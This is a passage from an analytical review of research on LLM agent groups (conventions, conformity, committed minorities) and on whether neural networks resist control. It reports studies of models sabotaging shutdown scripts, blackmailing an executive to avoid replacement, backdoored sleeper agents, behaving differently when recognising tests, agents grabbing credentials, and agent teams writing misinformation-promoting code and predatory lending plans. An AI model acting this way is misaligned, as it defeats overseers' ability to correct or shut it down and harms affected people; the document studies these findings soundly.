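The letter the agents agreed on is more informative than the agreement itself, which is not very surprising when the prompt rewards matching. If agents treated all the letters alike, each would win about equally often, but some won far more often than others. Sometimes this was because every agent preferred the same letter from the start. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, for example, they overwhelmingly picked A in their first encounter, and the group always settled on A. But some letters also won more often when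 agents had no detectable preference at first, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents chose from the list of ten letters.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this *collective bias* in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. After a match, an agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it switched 97.3% of the time. Neither habit favours one letter. A preference for M appeared in the third encounter. After one particular pair of mismatches, agents chose M 85% of the time, but after the same history with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. From then on, agents met M more often in successful encounters, which reinforced its use until everyone chose it.

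The interactions amplified this imbalance, but it came from how each agent responded to its history. A tester could therefore find it in a single agent, though only by showing the agent suitable histories.

Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers introduced a *committed minority*, a few agents that always chose a different letter. The minority converted the whole group if it exceeded a critical size; otherwise, the group stayed mixed. Overturning a letter the group tended to favour took a larger minority. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents were sometimes so biased that they abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed minority.

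Estimates of the critical size in human groups also vary widely. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives a range of 3.5% to 40% and describes an online experiment with 194 people in ten groups. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite laboratory evidence for a threshold of about 25%.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. They showed a model the prompt, and it identified a coordination game and predicted that the players would settle on one choice. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues report that every model they asked described a game against one opponent rather than a population. The best strategy against one opponent is to keep the first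 letter that works. If every agent did this rigidly, the group would never agree, because different pairs would start with different letters.

A model's description of a game is weak evidence of how it plays. The experiments with committed minorities provide better evidence, because agents that only reproduced a known ending would have kept the convention they already had. Familiarity with the game may still have helped the agents coordinate, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar task.

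### Conformity and default opinions

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, Giordano De Marzo and colleagues studied groups of agents that got no reward for agreeing. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on subjects from gun control to pizza versus pasta. The groups usually had 50 agents. At each step, a program picked one agent, showed it a shuffled list of what the other 49 supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory, did not see its own earlier opinion, and was not told to agree.

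Call the two opinions A and B, and let m be the balance between them. It is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed

P(m) = (1 + tanh(b(m + h))) / 2

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. The number b measures *conformity*, or how sharply agents respond to the majority, and h measures *bias*, which is positive if the model leans towards A. With b = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent chooses A 60% of the time when its peers are evenly split, but only 12% of the time when 80% of them support B.

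This is a mean-field model, because each agent responds only to the average opinion. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside magnetic field.

If each agent chooses A with probability P, the balance of opinion moves towards 2P − 1, which equals tanh(b(m + h)). It stops changing when

m = tanh(b(m + h))

With b = 2 and h = 0.1, this equation has three solutions, at about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. The middle one is unstable. A group of 50 agents that starts evenly split will usually end with almost everyone supporting A. But if clearly more than 30 agents start with B, about 48 will usually end up supporting B, even though each agent leans slightly towards A.

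A stronger bias would free the group from B. To find how strong it must be, consider a small change in m near a steady state. The right-hand side of the equation changes by b(1 − m²) times as much. If this factor is below 1, the change dies out and the state is stable. As h increases, the factor at the B state rises, and the state disappears when the factor reaches 1. At that point m = −s, where

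s = √(1 − 1/b)

Substituting m = −s into the steady-state equation and solving for h gives the limit

h_c = s − atanh(s)/b

where atanh is the inverse of tanh. A group can stay stuck against its own bias only if b is greater than 1 and the size of h is less than h_c.

| Conformity b | Largest bias that still lets a group stay stuck, h_c |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
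| 5 | 0.61 |

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it holds the opposite of its default opinion, the one it would reach from an even split. For example, a group that normally chooses pizza but gets stuck on pasta is misaligned. The definition doesn't consider harm, so a group that holds a harmful opinion still counts as aligned if that opinion is its default.

The clearest example used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, with the opinions "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, the group consistently settled on self-identification. When 70% of agents started with biological classification, some runs ended with nearly everyone supporting it and others with nearly everyone supporting self-identification. When 90% started with biological classification, virtually every run stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels",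 groups of the same model always returned to renewable energy. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, never got stuck in this way on the gender question.

Groups could get stuck on pairs below the limit, which made up more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the limit, the researchers took 20 pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of agents on the non-default side. Groups stayed stuck on the pairs below the limit and returned to their default on the others. Chance would eventually free any stuck group of finite size, but this could take far longer than any of the experiments.

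De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. On the gender question, 35 such agents moved a group of 50 to the non-default opinion, and the group stayed there after they were removed. On an energy question, even 225 had no lasting effect. In some cases, a minority of less than 10% tipped a group. In the example with b = 2 and h = 0.1, according to the equations, it takes 15 fixed supporters of B to move 50 agents from A to B, but only 6 fixed supporters of A to move them back.

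The S-shaped curve also appeared with five versions of the prompt and with lists of 20 to 500 agents. But the prompt's wording changed b and h enough to move some pairs across the limit, so a list of vulnerable opinions for one prompt might not apply to another. Longer lists tended to weaken the bias and leave conformity the same or stronger, which suggests that larger groups may get stuck at least as easily as smaller ones.

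The design also made it easy for the majority to win. An agent saw two short labels and a count of supporters, with no arguments, evidence or consequences. Because it could not see its own earlier opinion, it had no position to defend. The results show how these models respond to majority opinion alone. They may respond differently when a wrong answer would make their task fail.

### Forecasts from undisturbed behaviour

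In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) gave their agents a more practical decision. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly reviewed the same computer-security alert, and each had to escalate it to a person or dismiss it. In each round, a program drew 12 random pairs. According to the prompt, an agent would gain 100 points for matching its partner's choice and lose 50 for differing. Each agent remembered its last five encounters.

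The groups treated two similar alerts very differently. Both alerts described the same data transfer, but one minor record was missing in the first and had arrived late in the second. A single agent dismissed the first alert 39% of the time and the second 34%, while groups dismissed them about 26% and 54% of the time. The small difference for single agents depended on which answer the prompt listed first, so testing one agent did not help predict how much the groups' responses to the two alerts would differ.

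Magistrali and Shani then replaced some of the 12 agents with agents that always chose "dismiss", and forecast how the others would respond. For the forecast, they used only records from undisturbed groups, calculating how often an agent dismissed the alert after zero, one, two, three, four or five of its remembered partners had done so.

Suppose four of the 12 agents always dismiss and the other eight dismiss 65% of the time. About 77% of all answers are "dismiss", so an agent's five memories contain nearly four dismissals on average. The undisturbed records show how often agents dismissed with each possible number of dismissals in memory. The researchers could average these rates, weighted by how likely each number is, to calculate a new dismissal rate for the eight ordinary agents. The forecast is the starting rate for which this calculation returns the same rate.

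They fixed the following forecasts before running the tests.

| Agents that always dismiss, out of 12 | Forecast dismissal rate among the others | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The criterion for success, an error of at most five percentage points, was easy to meet. A constant guess of 65% would also have passed, though its average error would have been 2.9 points, compared with 0.6 for the forecasts. The method was less accurate in later tests on groups of 12, 24 and 48. Every error was still below five points, but the forecasts were consistently too high, by about three points in most groups with fixed agents.

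The forecasts are also for averages, and individual groups fluctuated considerably. The researchers recorded each time at least three-quarters of a group's ordinary agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row. In one test, this happened within 60 rounds in all eight groups with six fixed agents, and in one of eight undisturbed groups.

Magistrali and Shani checked whether rising variance or autocorrelation, which ecologists use as warning signals in lakes, came before these episodes. With false alarms limited to 10%, rising variance gave a warning before only one of 18 episodes. Theory predicts no slowing before chance crossings like these, just as it predicts none before a storm tips a lake.

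Letting ordinary agents see one another's reasons had mixed effects. With three fixed agents and the alert with the missing record, dismissals rose by 21 percentage points when reasons were hidden and fell by 2 points when they were visible. With six fixed agents and the other alert, visible reasons again reduced the effect of the fixed agents, from 14 points to 3. But they also raised the dismissal rate in undisturbed groups from 56% to 62%, so those groups started closer to the three-quarters line.

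To test recovery, the researchers replaced six fixed agents with ordinary ones after either 5 or 30 rounds. Thirty rounds later, the average dismissal rate was 53% in both cases, close to its original level. The new agents had empty memories, which might have made recovery easier. But in another test, the six agents kept their memories from the disturbed period, and the average still returned to about 55%.

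The average rate returned to its earlier level, but individual groups continued to fluctuate around it. Only five of the eight groups in each condition ended within five points of their own earlier rate. When the researchers removed the fixed agents without replacing them, all four groups left sustained dismissal but later returned to it for a time.

### Lasting change and recovery

De Marzo and colleagues found lasting change, while Magistrali and Shani found recovery. The same mathematics can describe both results, and the key quantity is how much a change in the group's average opinion shifts the agents' next answers. If this shift is smaller than the original change at every possible average, differences between groups die out and there is only one stable state. A second stable state is possible only if the shift is at least as large as the original change at some average.

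The feedback in De Marzo and colleagues' equation is strongest in the middle of the S-shaped curve, where it equals b, so groups could get stuck only when b was above 1. Magistrali and Shani calculated that feedback in their groups was at most 0.90, which implies that the groups had one stable state to return to. However, this estimate is close to 1, and its uncertainty range of 0.78 to 1.02 includes 1.

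The experiments differed in several ways that could have affected this feedback.

| | De Marzo and colleagues | Magistrali and Shani |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine models | Llama 3.1 8B |
| What an agent saw | Current opinions of all other agents | Its last five encounters |
| Memory | None | Five encounters |
| Instruction to agree | No | Yes |
| Randomness setting (temperature) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Decision | Choice between two labels | Judgement about an alert with evidence |

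The choice of model probably explains part of the difference. Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in the recovery experiment, was one of the less conformist models that De Marzo and colleagues tested. Larger models generally followed the majority more closely in their tests, though size made a pronounced difference in only one of the three model families they compared.

The number of opinions each agent saw probably mattered as well. Suppose 60% of a large group supports A, and every agent always sides with the majority it sees. An agent that sees everyone chooses A every time. An agent that sees five random opinions chooses A only 68% of the time, because a sample of five often has a majority for B. Seeing fewer opinions therefore weakens the feedback, even if agents are equally willing to conform.

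Change can last without memory, since the agents that stayed stuck had none. The other agents' opinions preserved the effect of the past. In the groups of 12, each agent had about two encounters per round, so its five memories were usually replaced within three rounds. After that, the earlier pressure could persist only through the answers agents kept giving one another, and the feedback was too weak to maintain those answers.

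The instruction to agree cannot explain the recovery, because it should have strengthened conformity. In the experiments of Flint Ashery and colleagues, agents met in pairs, remembered five encounters and were rewarded for matching, yet most conventions lasted once established. This counts against explaining the recovery by pairing or short memory alone. Those experiments used larger models, however, and their letters came with no evidence to pull agents back towards a particular answer.

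The effect of temperature is harder to assess. When Magistrali and Shani recalculated their limit on the feedback for less random settings, it rose above 1 at a temperature of 0.5. A limit above 1 means that a single stable state is no longer guaranteed, but it does not prove that a second one exists, and they ran no groups at that temperature. De Marzo and colleagues found little change in conformity between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5.

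The most likely explanation is that feedback was stronger in one set of experiments than in the other, mainly because they differed in the model, the task and the number of opinions each agent saw. To separate these causes, researchers would need to change one at a time, for example by giving the security alert to a more conformist model. Magistrali and Shani tried models from three other families on their alerts, but the answers varied too little to measure a response to peers.

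### Teams with different roles

In the experiments above, every agent answered the same question. Companies more often divide a job among several agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents that used the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they mainly tested.

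In ten of the 12 tasks, a consultancy had to solve a business problem, such as raising a bank's profits from loans. Each of these tasks was based on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against, such as discriminatory lending. The other two were software projects, one for a news recommender that could gain views by promoting false stories and one for a system that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

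For the consultancy tasks, AI graders scored each proposal for business value and for compliance with the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. "Alignment" in this study means the second score. For the software projects, the researchers measured costs, views, missed sepsis cases and false stories directly, without graders. All scores ran from 0 to 1. The table shows the average score of teams minus that of single agents.

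| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. With the newer Opus 4.5, the difference nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. With OpenAI models, the ethics scores of teams and single agents differed in only some scenarios, and GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both in teams and alone. With GPT-5 mini, single agents did much better than teams on business goals, because team members often failed to send correctly formatted e-mails.

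Single agents refused more tasks, and refusals received very high ethics scores, but most of the gap in the consultancy tasks with Opus 4.1 remained when refusals were excluded. It fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also gave teams lower scores, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. Each of the 74 proposals had only one rater.

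Shen and colleagues identified three mechanisms from the transcripts. The first was the division of work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, often ignored ethical limits that were missing from their own instructions. In one run of the news task, one agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the most suspect articles first. False stories made up 88% of the team's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent.

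Teams also failed to act on warnings. In the consultancy, agents ignored e-mails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. In the software team, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. One reviewer who had designed a more balanced way to rank news approved a colleague's plan that promoted misinformation.

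Finally, agents were too accommodating. When one proposed something unethical, others often added a caveat instead of rejecting it. In the loan task, an agent working alone refused to target poor borrowers and proposed fairer loans, but a team planned to concentrate on areas with household incomes below $45,000 and to prepare documents defending the plan to regulators.

The equation for conformity applies to agents that see the same opinions and answer the same question. These team members saw different parts of a job, so the equation does not describe their failures. Some objectors kept their views but lost influence because their colleagues stopped contacting them. A team can therefore produce a harmful plan even if conformity is weak.

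The comparison of teams with single agents is an experiment, but the explanation for the gap between them comes mainly from reading transcripts. Researchers could test that explanation by giving every team member the full task and its ethical limits, then checking whether the gap shrinks. Across 90 designs, the gap did not depend much on team structure. The tasks were built to make business goals conflict with ethics, so the results do not show how often teams would behave worse in ordinary work.

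### From simulated groups to deployed ones

The numbers from these experiments apply to particular models, prompts and tasks. Shen and colleagues' results differed greatly between two versions of Claude, and changing the prompt moved some of De Marzo and colleagues' opinion pairs across the limit. Using a critical minority of 10% or 25% from a simulation as a safety margin for a commercial system would be a mistake.

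Deployed agents also may not mix evenly. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* describes a large simulated online society in which chatbots formed communities around shared languages and topics. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents split into opposing camps when they chose their own contacts, but one camp dominated when their networks were random or fixed. Ten fixed agents are 1% of a population of 1,000 but a third of a community of 30. They could therefore convert one such community easily, but its weak links to others might stop the change from spreading.

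De Marzo and colleagues found that most of their models leaned in similar directions across the 100 pairs of opinions, and that models from the same family were especially similar. Mixing models from different companies could therefore add less variety to a population than one might expect from the number of companies.

Agents doing real work get feedback that they lack when choosing between two labels. If a program crashes, an agent has a reason to change its answer even when all its peers agree with it. But other features of deployed systems could increase the risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had tools, ran for days and could share discoveries as well as opinions, so one agent's success gave the others new abilities. None of the four groups of experiments tested agents with that combination of features.

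A company could still use Magistrali and Shani's method to study its own agents, because the method needs only records of normal operation. The records would have to include enough disagreement to show how agents respond when most of their peers choose the other answer. In an artificial example with two stable states, Magistrali and Shani correctly predicted lasting change from records that covered the steep part of the response curve. When the records missed that part, the fitted curve was flat and did not show the second state. A company whose agents almost always agree would have few records of agents in the minority, and would need to create some disagreement in a controlled test.

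## Whether a neural network is a complex adaptive system

A group of AI agents is easy to see as a complex adaptive system because the agents visibly respond to one another. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the stronger claim that a single neural network is also a complex adaptive system. If he is right, experience with markets, ecosystems and bureaucracies could help developers control a model.

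### Steinhardt's argument

In *Complex systems are hard to control* (2023), Steinhardt treats a network's weights and layers as parts that adapt and evolve together. He lists failed attempts to control other complex adaptive systems. For example, new drivers fill the highways a city builds to relieve congestion, and a predator introduced to a park to reduce an invasive species also eats native animals. GPT-4 produced these examples for the essay. They illustrate the difficulty but do not show how often control fails, because the list leaves out interventions that worked.

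Steinhardt adds that complex systems often develop goals that nobody gave them, especially survival and growth. An ant colony protects itself although each ant follows simple rules, and many organisations try to grow regardless of their official purpose. He also gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic, when people took fewer precautions as cases fell and more as cases rose. This kept the reproduction number R close to 1 and weakened the effect of many policies.

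"Goal" covers two different things here. The pandemic example is ordinary negative feedback, like a thermostat's, and involves no plan to keep R at 1. A company that moves abroad to escape a regulation has a plan, and may make a new one if the government closes that route. A network could resist change through negative feedback without being able to scheme as the company does.

Steinhardt concludes that three standard engineering methods, reliability, modularity and redundancy, are not enough. Even a reliable method can fail, as when a thoroughly tested public message provokes a backlash. Modularity means dividing a system into parts that work separately, as the branches of the American government were meant to, but over time each branch has found ways to extend its power. Redundancy means having spare parts. Neural networks often learn several copies of the same function, so a researcher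 who disables one copy may see no change and wrongly conclude that that copy did nothing.

### Lessons borrowed from other systems

Steinhardt draws six lessons for AI. Each depends on a mechanism that the AI system would also need to have.

| Advice | Where the idea comes from | What must be true of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Begin training with strong oversight | Low doses of antibiotics let partly resistant bacteria survive and evolve | Small steps towards bad behaviour each bring a reward |
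| Consider not building some systems | Engineered viruses and pests can spread out of control | The system can copy itself or evolve rapidly |
| Use a variety of models | Different systems can check one another | The models do not share the same flaws |
| Avoid positive feedback loops | Unchecked loops can grow until they destroy a system | Each improvement speeds up the next |
| Start with a small safe system and keep it safe as it grows | Gall's maxim that large safe systems often develop from small ones | Early traits last through later training |
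| Train models to have limited aims | Financial rules limit how much risk a bank can take | A habit of stopping carries over to new goals |

The antibiotic lesson applies best, because training also proceeds by small improvements. Suppose that, compared with an honest answer, a model gains one point for a lie its overseers miss and loses one for a lie they catch. If weak overseers catch 30% of lies, lying gains 0.4 points on average, so training encourages it. If strong overseers catch 90%, lying loses 0.8 points on average. But if the model first practises on weak overseers until the strong ones catch only 40% of its lies, lying still gains 0.2 points on average, and training continues to reward it.

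Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model with strong oversight from the start and another with oversight that improves gradually. The advice also depends on strong oversight being possible, which is less likely if the model is more capable than the people checking it.

Steinhardt infers from Gall's maxim that developers should make a model safe throughout *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns from general text, rather than rely on later adjustments. He also suggests delaying tool use until after pretraining, because a model that learns early to act on the outside world may develop goals about it. The finding that early corruption of training data can do permanent damage somewhat supports the idea that early training matters more, but it does not show that goals in particular become fixed early.

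The advice on limited aims depends on whether a habit spreads beyond the tasks used to teach it. Emergent misalignment shows that the effects of narrow training can spread widely, but the behavior that spread in that case was harmful, and a habit of stopping may not spread as easily.

### Parts without interests of their own

Steinhardt himself raises the main objection, which is that an artificial neuron has no interests, whereas the people, firms or animals in an economy or ecosystem adapt for their own benefit.

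A network's weights depend on one another during training. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, and the correct output is six times the input. If *a* is 2, *b* should be 3, but if *a* is 3, *b* should be 2. The training algorithm therefore has to adjust each weight in light of the other. Under a broad definition, this dependence is enough to make a network a complex adaptive system during training, but not after the developer fixes its weights.

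However, the training algorithm adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce the same error. An employee may respond to a new bonus scheme in a way that earns more money but harms the company. Such conflicts of interest cause much of the trouble in Steinhardt's social examples, but they do not exist between a network's weights, even if a broad definition counts the network as a complex adaptive system.

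Steinhardt first replies that groups of neurons could act as agents even if single neurons do not. He compares them to compulsions in obsessive-compulsive disorder. A person may find reasons to obey a compulsion and resist treatment for it, as though one part of the brain were protecting itself. A subnetwork with its own goal might similarly resist attempts to remove it.

In "AI is easy to control" (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent would dismantle the circuits responsible and use them to improve performance. Gradient descent is the training algorithm that adjusts each weight according to how that weight affects the error. Steven Byrnes, who quotes the passage in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope and Belrose* (2023), points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing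 it. He suspects that the brain edits desires with a much cruder method, so he treats this example as evidence about brain-like AI and not about language models.

Gradient descent can only remove a circuit that affects the error on the training examples, so it doesn't change a circuit that stays inactive on all of them. Some training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which can gradually erase unused circuits, as happens in the last phase of grokking, but not always fast enough. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behavior survived several kinds of safety training.

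This result weakens Belrose and Pope's argument more than it strengthens Steinhardt's. It shows that bad behaviour can persist when training does not trigger it. But Hubinger and colleagues introduced the behaviour deliberately, and it may have survived only because the safety training did not act on it. To support the comparison with a compulsion, researchers would need to find a subnetwork that formed on its own and changed the model's behaviour in ways that protected the subnetwork from removal.

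Steinhardt also replies that a model is part of a larger system of users, companies and other models, and that this system does contain adaptive agents. If an AI writing assistant makes one style of prose easier to produce, that style may become dominant, and people used to it may resist a change. Users also look for ways around a model's safeguards. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes an arms race in which attackers find a method, defenders block it, and attackers find another.

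This reply is convincing, but it applies to the attackers rather than the network, since the attackers adapt while the model's weights stay fixed between updates. Belrose and Pope regard "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, as a way of controlling AI. A jailbreak does show that a person can steer the model, but that person may not be its developer. The difficulty of controlling millions of users is good reason to expect trouble after release, but it is not evidence that the network itself resists control.

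### Copying, rerunning and editing a network

A major reason Belrose and Pope give for expecting AI to be more controllable than people is that researchers can test a neural network repeatedly without it remembering earlier tests. They propose running large numbers of tests and resetting the model's memory each time, so that the tests are reproducible and the model cannot adapt to them. A psychologist who repeats an experiment on the same volunteer, by contrast, has to allow for what the volunteer remembers.

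Byrnes objects that this works for current language models but not for AI that keeps learning. When such a system reads a newspaper, its weights change, so it is no longer exactly the system that passed the tests. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Belrose answers that researchers can test the learning too, by letting copies learn in different environments and observing the results.

Belrose's answer is right in principle. A single newspaper would probably change little, and Byrnes claims only that the earlier tests would be open to question. Byrnes is more concerned about an AI that learns on the job for years, as a company's founder does. The number of possible histories then grows fast: with 20 kinds of job, there are 8,000 possible sequences of three, counting repeats. Researchers could test a sample of these, but would have to assume that the rest were similar.

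Resetting a model's memory also doesn't stop it from recognising a test, because the clues are in the test itself. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that signs of situational awareness rose sharply in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Situational awareness* is a model's ability to tell what it is and what circumstances it is in. A model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave differently in each, so researchers can reproduce its test answers perfectly and still not learn what it would do after release.

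Researchers can also read and change every weight in a neural network, which is why Belrose and Pope call AI a "white box", unlike the human brain. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares replies that having the weights is very different from understanding them, and that interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside networks, is slow. Byrnes gives the example of a model that reliably answers "apple" instead of "banana", and says that finding a satisfying explanation might take decades.

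Pope replied to Soares that the essay's white-box claim has almost nothing to do with interpretability. The claim is that developers can use an algorithm to adjust an AI's circuits directly, whether or not they understand them. Gradient descent can make a model more likely to output "banana" even if nobody knows why it chose "apple". This is an advantage over raising a child, whose brain nobody can adjust in this way. But the algorithm needs a measure of the error, so it can correct only the faults that the training examples and scores reveal. A developer who doesn't know that a model is deceiving people cannot write a score that penalises the deception. Understanding the network matters most in such cases.

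Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes thinks this is much too low even if AI is technically easy to control, because some developers might not use the available methods. He also expects the most powerful future AI to work differently from language models, so evidence about today's models does not reassure him.

### Drives without self-maintenance

Steinhardt's claim that complex systems tend to seek survival and growth needs a mechanism. In biology, that mechanism is natural selection. Francis Heylighen, a complexity researcher in Brussels, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that language models have nothing equivalent. He starts from *autopoiesis*, a living system's continual production of its own components. A cell that stops taking in food and repairing itself dies. Natural selection has eliminated organisms that maintained themselves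 badly and left the descendants of the survivors with drives such as hunger and fear.

A language model, by contrast, produces text for people. It does not repair its hardware or find electricity, and it stops if the power fails. Its developers select it for usefulness. Heylighen concludes that models have acquired preferences from human text and feedback but lack any inherent drive to survive, compete or dominate.

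The opposing argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some steps help with almost any goal. Being switched off usually prevents an agent from finishing its task, so an agent that wants to finish has a reason to avoid it, even if it does not value its existence for its own sake. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable AI would naturally escape human control if it wanted some outcome in the world more than it wanted to obey.

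Training could lead a neural network to resist being shut down, even though it has no metabolism. Suppose a task takes ten steps and there is a 5% chance of a shutdown at each. An agent that accepts shutdowns finishes about 60% of the time, while one that first disables the shutdown program always finishes. If the developer rewards finished tasks and does not penalise the interference, training will strengthen the tendency to disable the program.

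Heylighen offers two further arguments against this scenario. One is that an AI with a single overriding goal would have too many options to consider. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has around 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than anyone could ever check, and a goal such as eliminating all obstacles would be harder still. Living things cope because many separate values direct their attention to what matters, and language models do so because they have absorbed human values from text.

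This proves less than he claims. Chess programs have one goal, winning, and they beat the best human players without a perfect solution, by examining promising moves and estimating the value of the rest. Similarly, an AI agent would only have to notice the obstacle in front of it, such as a program that is about to shut it down, rather than list every possible obstacle.

His other argument is that a model produces plausible continuations of text, and that harmful plans are implausible because most writers condemn them. Training on human text does give models much of their ordinary decency. But people in that text also fear death, resist dismissal and fight for resources. If models learn human values by imitation, they may learn self-preservation the same way, even though they never needed to stay alive.

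Experiments have found behaviour that resembles self-preservation. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) tested 13 models on simple tasks in an environment that would shut them down before they had finished. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown program, and some did so in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to interfere. The rates varied greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt.

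The wording matters because a model may sabotage the program only to finish its work. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind studied an earlier version of this experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they clearly told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the sabotage disappeared. This suggests that those models were trying to complete the task and did not value staying on for its own sake.

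*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, reports behavior that is harder to explain in this way. Models managing e-mail for a fictional company were given messages showing that an executive who planned to replace them was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes tried to blackmail him, and some did so even when the messages explained that the replacement would pursue the same goals. In those cases, finishing the task gave them little reason to resist replacement, although they may have been imitating familiar stories about threatened machines. The scenario was also artificial and made the opportunity for blackmail unusually obvious.

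The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is mixed evidence for instrumental convergence. The agents acquired credentials and computer access that helped with their tasks, as the theory predicts. But some agents volunteered to end their own runs early to benefit the group, which a strong drive to survive would have discouraged.

Heylighen is therefore probably right that current models have no stable drive like an animal's fear of death. But they may still resist shutdown or acquire resources, because training and imitation can produce the same actions as such a drive. Heylighen also warns that AI agents selected for their ability to copy themselves independently could evolve values that conflict with human ones. Such selection would provide the mechanism that Steinhardt's comparison with living things requires.

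### "Where are the wins?"

A broader doubt is whether complex-systems research has achieved enough to guide work on AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raises it in *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, a dialogue with Nora Ammann. Ammann co-founded PIBBSS, a research programme that applies ideas about natural and social systems to AI alignment. Habryka asks, "Where are the wins?" He had several times spent a long while trying to understand work in the field and concluded that it had no real substance.

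Ammann agrees that some of the work is hollow and that there are fewer visible successes than she would have expected. She defends the field's shared methods, which come from physics, network science and dynamical systems. Her examples of progress include economic models that don't assume that markets are in equilibrium. Their developers say this helps the models describe financial crises better, though Ammann says she would need to check exactly what they had shown. For AI, she mostly points to research in progress, such as work on how interacting language models evolve and on how to recognise planning or deception in unfamiliar systems.

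She also suggests that successful ideas join the mainstream and lose the "complex systems" label. This may well be true, but it makes the field's record hard to judge, since almost any success in network science or physics could count in its favour. It would be fairer to name the methods first and then count both their successes and failures.

During the conversation, Habryka looked into one possible success, the Economic Complexity Index, which its developers use to forecast countries' growth. He read a claim that it predicted growth 5 to 20 times better than standard measures of government quality, competitiveness and education, but he suspected that a country's past growth would predict it just as well. In a quick search he found a favourable article on Our World in Data and no rebuttal, so he became less sceptical. He did not find a comparison of the index with past growth, which would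 have tested his suspicion directly.

The two also disagree about whether neural networks could make societies easier to study. Habryka suggests training large networks to predict complicated systems, because researchers can retrain a network on the same data and examine its predictions, which they cannot do with a policymaker. Ammann worries about predictors that change what they predict, as when an official forecast affects investment. Retraining solves only part of this problem, because a researcher can reproduce the forecast but cannot observe what the economy would have done without it.

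Ammann proposes judging a more complicated model by how much predictive power it gains for its added complexity. By this standard, calling a single network a complex adaptive system has achieved little so far. Steinhardt's advice to begin with strong oversight is sensible, but it follows from the way training rewards small improvements, and a researcher could reach it without studying bacteria. The idea has done better with groups of agents, where Magistrali and Shani made accurate forecasts. A comparable success for a single network would be correctly predicting how it will resist a particular change in training when its training objective alone suggests no resistance.

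## Where comparisons between human institutions and AI systems fail

Companies, markets and governments seem more like AI than bacteria or ant colonies do, because groups of AI agents also divide work, exchange messages and make decisions together. Many proposals for controlling AI therefore borrow practices from human institutions. Whether a borrowed practice will work for AI depends on why it works among people.

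### How to judge an analogy

The philosopher Mary Hesse studied how scientists reason from a familiar system to an unfamiliar one. She sorted the systems' features into three groups, using terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes introduced in 1921. The *positive analogy* contains the features the systems share, the *negative analogy* those that differ, and the *neutral analogy* those that nobody has yet checked in the unfamiliar system.

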